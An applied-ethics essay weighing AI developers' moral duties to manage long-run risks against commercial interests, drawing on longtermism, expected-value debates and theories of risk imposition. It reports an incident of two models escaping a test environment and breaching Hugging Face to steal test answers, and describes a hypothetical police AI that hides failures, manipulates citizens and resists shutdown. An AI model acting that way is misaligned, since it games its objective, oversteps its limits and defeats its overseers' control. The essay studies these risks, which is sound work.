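# AI Developers' Moral Duties to Manage the Long-Run Societal Risks of AI

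## What the question is and what counts as a long-run impact

Artificial intelligence may change society on a large scale and for a very long time. The question is whether the companies and people who build it therefore have a moral duty to manage the risks, and how such a duty would weigh against their commercial interests. This is a question in applied ethics, and it draws on older arguments about business, risk and future generations. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

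AI developers often have to choose between selling a new model now and giving their safety team more time, say six months to find out why the model sometimes slips past its monitors. Rivals would go on selling their models during the delay. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks that autumn, a pace that would produce about fifteen in six months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives a rough scale for the money at stake, since two such quarters come to $20 billion. A company that holds back one model would lose only part of that, because it would keep selling its older ones.

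Developers already face this dilemma. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and OpenAI's pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. We cannot tell from anonymous sources how many staff share the worry or whether it is justified. But senior people have said similar things under their own names. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting systems to do what their designers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep responsibly "scaling at maximum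 speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

### Effects that last

A long-run impact of AI is an effect that people would still feel many generations from now, for good or ill. Many harms from AI products are instead ordinary product harms, as when a chatbot gives bad medical advice. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) reviewed the literature on AI and society for long-run effects. They measure time from the decision to develop or deploy a system, and they take the far future to begin long after that, say 100 years. They thought AI might have such lasting effects because it looks like a general-purpose technology, as steam power and electricity were: people will probably use it almost everywhere, it leads to further inventions, and it has a lot of room for improvement.

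On their scheme an effect qualifies if it does one of four things:

- makes a global catastrophe more or less likely, for instance by helping someone discover a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people;
- makes premature human extinction more or less likely;
- makes lock-in more or less likely, that is, some important feature of the world, such as a totalitarian regime, becoming fixed for an extremely long time;
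- changes the world's trajectory in some other lasting way, so that life is better or worse at every later point, as the end of all disease would make it.

Catastrophe fits the category of long-run impacts least well. A catastrophe from which humanity fully recovered within a century would be terrible but not long-run, and Clarke and Whittlestone rely on separate arguments that such damage could last into the far future.

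They exclude effects that only make something happen sooner. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, they note, somebody else probably would have soon after, so his own effect on the far future may have "washed out". The same test applies to the six-month delay. If a rival sells an equivalent model next week, much of the good and harm from the company's own release may wash out too. The delay matters in the long run if something hard to reverse would otherwise happen during it, or if it changes what other companies do.

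Clarke and Whittlestone found possible long-run impacts, good or bad, in each of five areas. In science, software that proposes hypotheses and runs tests can work in many copies at all hours, and it might reach results that human teams would not, such as a way to slow ageing. The same speed would help someone with little expertise engineer a dangerous pathogen, while regulators fell further behind. The examples from 2022 were AlphaFold 2, which brought a breakthrough on how proteins fold, and Elicit, a research assistant that ran on the language model GPT-3 and helped with literature reviews. Both now look modest. Mills reported that by November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei,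 wrote that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code that the big AI companies use.

AI might help negotiators draft commitments that states can rely on, such as a contract for nuclear disarmament. It might also issue a false warning of an imminent attack, or let one state disable another's nuclear command through a cyberattack. Clarke and Whittlestone thought AI was more likely to worsen conflict, because they saw more investment in the capabilities that do so. The concern about cyberattacks no longer rests only on projection. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its safety framework, the company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it will respond.

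The good pathway for power and inequality is the least developed of all. Faster growth could lift many people out of poverty, but Clarke and Whittlestone had trouble finding any literature on how AI might reduce inequality in a lasting way. On the bad pathway, a company with more data, computing power and talent builds better products, wins more of the market, and so gathers still more of all three. At the extreme, a small group controls systems so far ahead of everyone else's that it can dominate the rest of the world. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, according to Mills, and people there have debated keeping future ones for internal use only. That would be a safety measure, but it would also leave very few people in control of the strongest systems.

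Clarke and Whittlestone use "shared knowledge" to mean how a society produces information and decides what to believe. Machine learning had already helped forecasters track Zika and Covid-19, and better tools could help people reason about hard problems. But persuasion tools that adapt to each listener could split the public into groups that have no trusted source in common, which would make the next pandemic harder to fight. The survey's examples of synthetic misinformation came from GPT-3 and the image generator BigGAN, which newer models have long since surpassed.

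The remaining long-run impact is on the values that steer humanity's future. AI might question people's moral reasoning, as Socrates did, before they make irreversible decisions. Or people might lose control to AI systems with their own goals. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of police forces that hand decisions to a system trained with rewards for low *reported* crime. At first reported crime falls and policing seems to improve. The forces train fewer officers, which makes it harder to stop relying on the system. As the system grows more sophisticated, it also lowers the figure by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Eventually it resists being switched off, because reported crime would then rise.

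In 2022, Clarke and Whittlestone wrote that failures of this type looked like "amusing anecdotes". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described a more serious one. Two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Like the imaginary police system, they pursued the score instead of the task. The incident was far from a catastrophe, since Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own. Clarke and Whittlestone had asked whether to expect "warning shots", small disasters that would spur more work on alignment. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) used the same phrase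 for that summer's incidents.

### Whose duty, and what sort

The fact that AI could lead to a bad future does not by itself give anyone a duty. "Developer" can mean a company, the executives who run it or the engineers who build the systems, and they may owe different things. Only the company can adopt a release policy that outlasts its staff. Philosophers dispute whether an organisation can have duties in the full sense or whether this is shorthand for its members' duties, but law and everyday speech treat companies as if they can. Executives decide whether to release a particular model. An engineer usually cannot stop a release, but may be the first to know what is wrong with the model, and can report it, refuse a task or resign. Engineers themselves are unsure how far their responsibility extends. One developer in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) first said that responsibility need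 not lie with any specific group, then said that only developers who know the data could remove a system's bias.

"Responsibility" can mean blame, as when we ask who was at fault for the Hugging Face breach. It can also mean a forward-looking obligation to bring something about or prevent it, as when we ask what OpenAI must do before it trains its next model. Someone can have such an obligation without being to blame. For example, a doctor who happens on a car crash ought to help even though she had no part in causing it. Responsibilities for long-run impacts are nearly all forward-looking, because the people who built the system will be dead by the time a lock-in has hurt anyone born under it.

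Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts who bears responsibility for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. They divided responsibility into capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. Expert ratings cannot settle a moral question, but the view that developers bear a special responsibility is evidently not a fringe one among specialists.

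A duty not to harm is also different from a duty to benefit, and most people think it is stricter. They think a factory must not poison a river, but are much less sure that it must pay to clean up rivers it never touched. The six-month choice involves both duties, because releasing the model too early may help criminals break into hospitals, while releasing it late may deny patients a drug it would have helped to find. The positions below disagree about whether those patients have been harmed or have only missed a benefit.

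Moral duties also extend beyond legal ones. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the US government's review of frontier models was voluntary in August 2026. Declining the review would not have broken any rule, but it might still have been wrong.

### Expected value and externality

Expected value, an idea from economics that recurs throughout the debate, is the sum of the values of a choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Saeri and colleagues report that their panel, on average, gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if everyone carried on as usual. One of their markers for a catastrophe was more than $100 billion in losses. If the loss were exactly $100 billion, the expected loss would be 0.215 × $100 billion = $21.5 billion. If six months of safety work lowered the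 chance by one percentage point, a figure chosen only for illustration, the work would be worth 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion in expectation, even though in most futures it would make no noticeable difference. The 21.5 percent figure is an average of expert judgments, since nobody has observed how often such catastrophes occur.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in the price. Suppose the company would bear only $5 billion of the $100 billion loss, through lawsuits and departing customers, while strangers bore the rest. The safety work is then worth 0.01 × $5 billion, or $50 million, to the company. If the delay costs it $500 million in profit, the company loses money by waiting, even though on these figures waiting is better for the world. Benefits can also be external, as when a cheap new drug helps patients who never paid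 the AI company. The problem is worst for long-run impacts, because people who do not exist yet cannot buy from the company or sue it.

### What managing risk can mean

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The concrete steps open to a developer run from mild to drastic:

- research into how to make systems safe and keep them under human control;
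- testing and monitoring, which cost more than one might guess: OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power it was monitoring;
- disclosure of incidents, test results and known weaknesses;
- support for regulation, or for the means to coordinate: in July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, which thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces in full, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development;
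- restriction, such as release to selected partners first;
- delay: OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold;
- stopping, which can mean abandoning one system, a decision that *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) traces in some cases to ethical concerns, or giving up a whole line of work, as in the open letter in the AI Safety Newsletter that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support.

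A company may delay a model because it needs time to fix it or because everybody else needs time to prepare for it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, giving the second reason, that society needs time "to harden" around new capabilities. So "developers must manage the risks" can be a modest demand or a ruinous one, and a person may accept a duty to test while rejecting any duty to wait.

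### Five positions

Five answers dominate the argument. Their holders would put them roughly like this:

1. AI could decide the prospects of a vast number of future people, so even a small cut in the risk of extinction or lock-in outweighs almost any commercial gain.
2. Nobody may expose others to grave danger without their agreement, and a developer who does so wrongs them even if the harm never comes.
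3. Developers understand their systems best, control them and profit from them, so the duty to manage the risks falls on them in particular.
4. A company owes its owners profit within the law and the rules of fair dealing, and writing those rules is the job of governments.
5. AI can prevent so much death and poverty that the first duty is to deliver it, since, in the words of the investor Marc Andreessen that *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes, "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

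These positions can overlap. Someone who thinks a company's only duty is to make a profit within fair rules may want governments to make those rules very strict. Where the positions conflict, much depends on foresight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. A duty about effects a century away requires even more foresight. People also disagree about whether competition excuses a developer or only changes what it owes. The experts Nolan cites say that no company can credibly slow down alone without risking losing ground to less cautious rivals. Another disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable and who may decide. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work while Anthropic, as Axios reported, held that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.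 Each company decided for itself what risk to accept. How far anyone should trust companies to make that decision depends partly on how they have acted when safety cost them money.

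## The argument from the size and persistence of the effects

Many people who think that developers must manage AI's long-run risks begin with the number of people who could live in the future. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Future people matter morally, and they do not matter less because they will live later.
2. AI could change how those people live, or whether they live at all, and the change could last for a very long time.
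3. Some of these changes depend on what companies and governments choose now.
4. Those choices therefore carry enormous stakes, and whoever makes them ought to give the far future great weight.

The claim that future people count is the easiest to accept. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley hold that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. If a company buries waste that will poison a child in 200 years, the fact that the child does not exist yet hardly excuses the company.

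Philosophers call this outlook longtermism. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) defines its moderate form as the view that making the long-run future go better is a key moral priority. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends the stronger view that the effect on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. It divides this view into two claims. The first, about value, is that in the most important decisions people now face, the options that are best overall are also close to the best for the far future and do most of their good there. The second, about duty, is that people ought to choose those options. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, just as they can agree that giving away all their savings would do the most good but deny that they must do so.

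The claim about value depends on how many people there will be. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years to go, and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. This is an average across possible futures, and most of it comes from even a small chance that people, or conscious computer programs, settle other star systems. They also consider estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, the lower of which corresponds to 10 billion lives a century for a million years, all on Earth.

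To apply this to AI, they suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1 percent over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert 1 percent of such catastrophes. The spending then cuts the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. With 10¹⁴ lives to come, that saves a billion lives in expectation, or 100 lives for every $100. They compare this with malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100.

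| Future lives | Chance of AI catastrophe | Share that $1 billion averts | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.1% | 1% | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1% | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.1% | 1% | 100 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001 |

On the assumptions in the bottom row, spending on bednets does more good than spending on AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill think that combination of numbers is unreasonable, but they admit there is no hard quantitative evidence of how much good AI safety work does. Changing two guesses about probability changes the answer by a factor of 100,000. The guess about spending also dates from 2021, when the only major foundation focused on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it. An extra billion dollars would achieve less once others had done the easiest work.

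### Effects that do not fade

Large numbers of future people matter to a decision only if something done now can affect them. Greaves and MacAskill accept that in some decisions the expected effects fade so fast that the near future matters most. But they point out that the world can enter a "persistent state", which it will probably stay in for an extremely long time. Extinction is the obvious example, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve twice. If the world could soon settle into either of two persistent states, making the better one more likely would have a benefit that does not fade.

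Lock-in would be another persistent state. Greaves and MacAskill imagine an authoritarian country that builds superintelligent AI well before anyone else and uses it to dominate the world. AI police detect every rebellion, and an AI army removes the possibility of a coup by human officers. Before he dies, the ruler hands control to an AI that shares his goals. Unlike a human dictator, this AI need never die, because people could copy it as easily as they copy software today.

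MacAskill has since widened the list of things that could lock in the future's course. His summary for Forethought, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists institutions enforced by advanced AI, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space and the first immortal beings. The longer essay it summarizes, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, concludes that people alive today are fairly likely to be able to have a lasting influence on the future. In the summary, he says he is not very confident that the events on his list will occur.

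*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that lock-in would not last forever, because even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This objection is weak here, because the argument only requires effects that last a tiny fraction of that time. The post raises a harder problem when it notes that MacAskill wants civilisation to have enough central power to halt change for a while and limit competition between values, since a body strong enough to prevent lock-in might also be strong enough to cause it.

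*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder 2022) offers a way to break down the question of how much of this is up to one developer. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds or takes away per unit of time. Persistence is how long that state of affairs lasts. Contingency is how much it depends on a particular agent's choice, given what would have happened otherwise.

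Suppose a company can sell a government a surveillance system that would keep an oppressive regime in power for 1,000 years. Significance is how much worse the regime makes life each year, and persistence is the 1,000 years it lasts. Now suppose there is a 90 percent chance that, if the company refuses, a rival will sell the same system a year later. Refusing then prevents 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9 years of oppression in expectation. The likely rival reduces the expected benefit of refusing by about nine-tenths, but refusing still prevents about a century of oppression in expectation.

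### Losing influence slowly

People could also lose control of their future without a dictator or a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without people. For more than a century, about 60 percent of US GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to supply it. If AI does the work more cheaply, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to supply what people want.

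The loss of human influence would spread from one part of society to another. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits needs its citizens less and so has less reason to represent them. Companies that have grown rich through automation can use their money to win over politicians and the public, and then automate more. Even the worst regimes of the past needed people to work and fight for them, which left those people some influence. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be irreversible because AI would remove that need. They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but no longer decide the economy's direction, from one in which people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

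*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption needs defending, because chip factories and power grids rely on working states and markets. An AI boom that weakened those institutions might also halt its own progress.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, it scores high on significance and persistence. Its contingency is low for any single company, because they expect firms that resist automation to lose out to firms that don't. A developer that refused to sell an AI accountant would probably send the customer elsewhere. It could do more by supporting rules that also bind its rivals, so the argument from large stakes supports a duty to help with collective action more clearly than a duty to hold back alone.

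MacAskill also thinks that avoiding catastrophe is only part of the task. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he distinguishes surviving, or avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from flourishing, or how good the future is if we survive. He supposes that we have an 80 percent chance of survival and that a surviving future would be only 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add 2 percent of the best feasible value (0.2 × 10 percent). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent (0.8 × 90 percent), or 36 times as much.

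The ratio measures the size of the problem, not how much anyone can do about it, and MacAskill considers doubt about whether anyone can do much to be the strongest argument against his view. His suggestions include preventing small groups from seizing power and giving advanced AI good, reflective values, while also making it corrigible (willing to accept correction). But a company that chose those values would gain great influence over the future, which is one of the things he fears. He also thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, so he recommends aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which many moral views can flourish, many futures remain open and people make major decisions thoughtfully. For a developer, this would mean taking special care over products that are hard to withdraw or that put a few people in charge.

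### Tiny probabilities and vast numbers

How far these numbers should move a developer is clearest for a single release. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considered GPT-5 shortly before OpenAI released it. If the release had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000.

He then counted the people who would never live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, so a 0.000001 chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 10 billion lives. By this method, a release that would almost certainly kill nobody is worse than one that would certainly kill everyone now alive but not affect later generations.

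Many people think the reasoning has gone wrong by this point. Häggström notes that under some of Bostrom's other estimates, which allow for settling distant galaxies or running minds on computers, even a 10⁻³⁰ probability of catastrophe gives trillions of expected deaths. He thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. Taken literally, the calculation would forbid even leaving the house. Häggström gives the 8,000 expected deaths very serious weight, but he will not call the release wrong based on the calculation alone.

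Fanaticism, as philosophers use the term, is the willingness to give up almost anything for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Greaves and MacAskill regard reliance on fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. In their example, you can save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, including the 1,000 you could have saved.

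Refusing all such gambles also has an implication that seems unreasonable. Greaves and MacAskill borrow an argument from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who start with a guaranteed benefit and then, at each step, lower its probability very slightly while making the prize far larger. Each step looks like an improvement, but the sequence ends in a fanatical bet. To avoid that bet, you must at some step refuse a slightly smaller chance of a larger prize, no matter how much larger it is.

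A developer may not need to settle whether acting on very small probabilities is fanatical. People wear seat belts even though the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive is about one in a million, and this isn't considered fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for how much $1 billion of AI safety spending would change the risk from AI is ten times that, at one in 100,000. On the same figures, a $10,000 donation would change the risk by only one in ten billion, so the worry about fanaticism applies more to individual donors than to large institutions. A frontier developer deciding whether to release its strongest model is probably closer to the large institution, though nobody has measured how much one release changes the risk.

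### If every century is dangerous

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepts expected value and still rejects the enormous numbers. In his simplest model every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and every century carries the same extinction risk, r. The expected value of the world is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

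If existential risk is 20 percent a century, the expected value of humanity's future is only four times the value of a single century, because humanity probably would not last long enough to enjoy the vast future that longtermists describe.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

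f × r × v/r = f × v.

In this model, the value of cutting the risk by a tenth does not depend on the size of the risk. At 20 percent, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.1v. At 2 percent, it adds 0.2 points to the chance of a future worth 50v, which is also a gain of 0.1v. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more of it, but the future being saved is worth proportionally less. The model therefore does not support the view, often held by people who think extinction is likely, that a higher risk makes prevention more valuable.

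Making later centuries more valuable strengthens the longtermist's case, but less so when risk is high. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the present one, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v. Cutting a 0.2 percent risk by the same proportion is worth 50v.

A better longtermist reply is that we are living through an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will fall if we get through it. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v. If the risk drops to 0.01 percent, the same cut is worth 160v. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the value falls back to about 0.1v. The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

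Thorstad doubts both that humanity will become wiser and that settling other planets would make it much safer. He finds the first claim short on detail. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but longtermists themselves think that most of the danger comes from human technology. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) adds that estimates often leave out background risk, the danger from threats other than the one being addressed, such as an engineered pandemic that kills everyone after humanity has survived AI.

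Thorstad's 2022 paper leaves open the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage the risks. The future would then be long and the stakes enormous again. But a single power in charge of everything is also what people fear from lock-in, so a longtermist who answers Thorstad this way has to explain why that power would be a good one.

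This gives a developer little excuse. Thorstad set out to show that reducing extinction risk might not be vastly more valuable than reducing poverty, whereas a developer usually weighs safety against revenue. If v is the 10 billion lives of an ordinary century, and a six-month delay would cut this century's extinction risk by a thousandth of its level, then the delay is worth 10 million lives by Thorstad's formula. The revenue at stake was at most about $20 billion, which would save 5 million lives if the company spent all of it on bednets at $4,000 a life. Nobody knows whether a delay would reduce the risk even that much, and a full comparison would also have to include the people whom a delayed medicine would have saved.

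### From large stakes to a duty

Even if we accept the numbers, we can conclude from them only which option is best. To derive a duty, Greaves and MacAskill add the principle that one ought to choose an option close to the best when an enormous amount of value is at stake, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious moral prohibition stands in the way. People already accept something like this in wartime, when they may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. The principle is compatible with absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on torture.

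Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the inference from high stakes to duty. He also appeals to the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect who will exist. Delaying an AI release by six months would change when some people meet and have children, and after a few generations the population would consist largely of different individuals. A woman living under a lock-in in 2300 might never have existed without the early release. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the release made her worse off.

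Greaves and MacAskill answer that climate policy also changes who will live, and governments plainly ought to act on climate change anyway. This shows that a duty can hold despite the non-identity problem, though not that it outweighs every duty to people who exist now. They similarly answer philosophers who refuse to add up tiny benefits across huge numbers of people by arguing that a citizen may have a duty to vote even though her vote barely helps any one person. They concede that their examples do not involve giving up a chance to save many identified people. That concession matters much more for a developer when waiting would deprive known patients of a treatment than when it would only cost shareholders money.

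Another question is who has the duty. Greaves and MacAskill write about societies and donors deciding what to fund and about individuals choosing careers. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the standard case covers only a small set of choices like these. That case easily covers an engineer deciding whether to join a safety team, because she is choosing a career. It fits a company's directors less well, since they manage other people's money and have not set it aside for doing good. Lost profit still looks like a minor sacrifice compared with extinction, but bankruptcy is a larger one and would also end the company's safety work.

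The argument so far does not single out developers, because the size of the future gives everyone a reason to act, including ministers, donors and chipmakers. Developers have a stronger reason where their choices make more difference, but if a minister could reduce the same risk more easily, the minister would have the stronger reason. A duty that falls on developers but not on ministers or donors must rest on something else, such as what developers know, control and earn.

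The argument also does not always favour caution. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may calculate that the future will go better if it builds the most powerful systems first, and it could then cite future generations as its reason for racing. The calculation might be right, but the company would be choosing the probabilities while its revenue depended on the result. Choosing convenient probabilities is easier still because it is doubtful whether anyone can foresee such distant effects, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

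In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach warn of a related misuse, arguing that AI developers and investors can promote worries about distant catastrophe to distract the public and governments from the harm their products do now. As evidence, they point out that institutes working on existential risk get much of their money from the billionaires who are building AI. Regulators have reason to be wary when a company talks about the far future to avoid rules about the present, although a suspicious motive does not make the argument false.

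### People already alive

Häggström now considers longtermism "an impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI. He sees no need to discuss people who might live a million years from now when AI may kill everyone by 2030. He puts the current risk of extinction from AI well into the double digits, in percent, and even a 10 percent risk means 800 million expected deaths among people now living. On that estimate, a parent who cares only about her own children has enough reason to want better testing, stronger safeguards and perhaps a pause.

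At lower probabilities, counting future people can change whether a release is justified. If the risk really is one in a million, a release that speeds up medical research might save more than the 8,000 people it kills in expectation, so someone who counts only the living could approve it. Someone who also counts the 10¹⁶ future people could approve it only if it made humanity's long-run survival more likely in some other way.

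The two outlooks also differ on harms that arrive slowly. MacAskill notes that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival, and those people would be among the victims of a sudden catastrophe. But they might do very well under the milder form of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, with cheap goods and a generous state income for the rest of their lives. Their great-grandchildren could inherit the income but have no power to keep it.

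## The argument from exposing people to risk without their agreement

According to this argument, a developer can wrong people by exposing them to a serious risk without their agreement, even if no harm follows. The objection is about what the developer owes each person, so it does not depend on adding up lives. Someone who distrusts every estimate of how many people might live in the future can still raise this objection.

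Häggström introduces the problem with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse. If he jumped without asking and landed safely, you would still have a complaint, and he could not justify the jump by saying that the time saved had earned him another fare.

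Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. Both hope for something useful, and both risk something far worse than the hoped-for good. He also lists three differences:

- We know the driver's chance of a crash, but nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model.
- GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it puts eight billion lives at stake instead of four.
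- The driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost nobody.

Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty to hold back than the driver has. The third clearly does. An unknown chance might also be much smaller than 1 percent, so the first does only if developers have to show that a model is safe, as Häggström believes. The second is less clear, because saving five minutes could never be worth a life, but a model that helps find a drug may save many lives. The passengers also chose to get into the taxi, and all of them would arrive sooner. A farmer who has never used GPT-5 made no such choice and may gain little from the model. But Altman cannot ask everyone on Earth, whereas the driver can ask three passengers in a few seconds.

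Judith Thomson calls a risk that never turns into harm a "pure risk". The Manhattan Project exposed the whole planet to one in July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb. Three of its physicists had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". We now know that it could not have happened. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, would still call it a risk, because he thinks that risk, in the sense that matters morally, depends on the evidence people have when they choose. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The report said that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but OpenAI released it even though the report also said that this needed more research.

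### Why imposing a risk might be wrong

In 2018, Google was testing self-driving cars on the streets of Chandler, Arizona, and residents threw rocks at the cars and slashed their tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) use this case to compare theories of why it can be wrong to impose a risk. They define imposing a risk as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else.

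To see what duties an AI developer would have under these theories, suppose a company releases a model that criminals could use to shut down hospitals. A patient on a ventilator who has never used the model spends a month at risk, but no attack happens and she goes home.

Aaron James would look at her lack of control. He holds that people have a basic interest in avoiding risks, especially risks they do not control. If a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep, he ignores that interest even if the gun does not fire. James thinks one way to respect this interest is to give people a suitable opportunity to control their exposure. The company could warn hospitals before the release, help them fix their systems and tell patients which hospitals had fixed theirs. But nobody could opt out of the danger from a model that escaped human control, so for the worst risks a developer could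 not respect people's interest in this way.

Kumar's account is easier to satisfy. A drunk driver who speeds past you has, in Kumar's words, "taken your life in his hands", and this wrongs you because you were entitled to expect drivers to keep the risk within acceptable limits. The patient is likewise entitled to expect the company to test its model, fix the weaknesses it finds and watch for misuse. If the company does all this and the remaining risk is acceptable, it has not wronged her, even without her agreement. But it is hard to say which limits are acceptable.

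John Oberdiek argues that whoever imposes a risk on another person claims an authority over that person's life that they do not have. He compares it to laying death traps in someone's path, which leaves that person fewer safe ways to go even if they never step on one. If the model puts every hospital at risk, the patient has no safe one to choose. On this view, a developer would have to leave people with enough safe options, including people who want nothing to do with AI.

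Maria Paola Ferretti also starts from options, but she is concerned with how many a person has overall. This gives the company a possible defence, because its model also creates options. It might translate the patient's letters or teach her children mathematics. On Ferretti's view, a company could also compensate people for a risk by giving them new options. *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation* distinguishes between compensating everyone who bears a risk and compensating only those whom it eventually harms. Compensating only those harmed might work for an attack on one hospital, but if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate.

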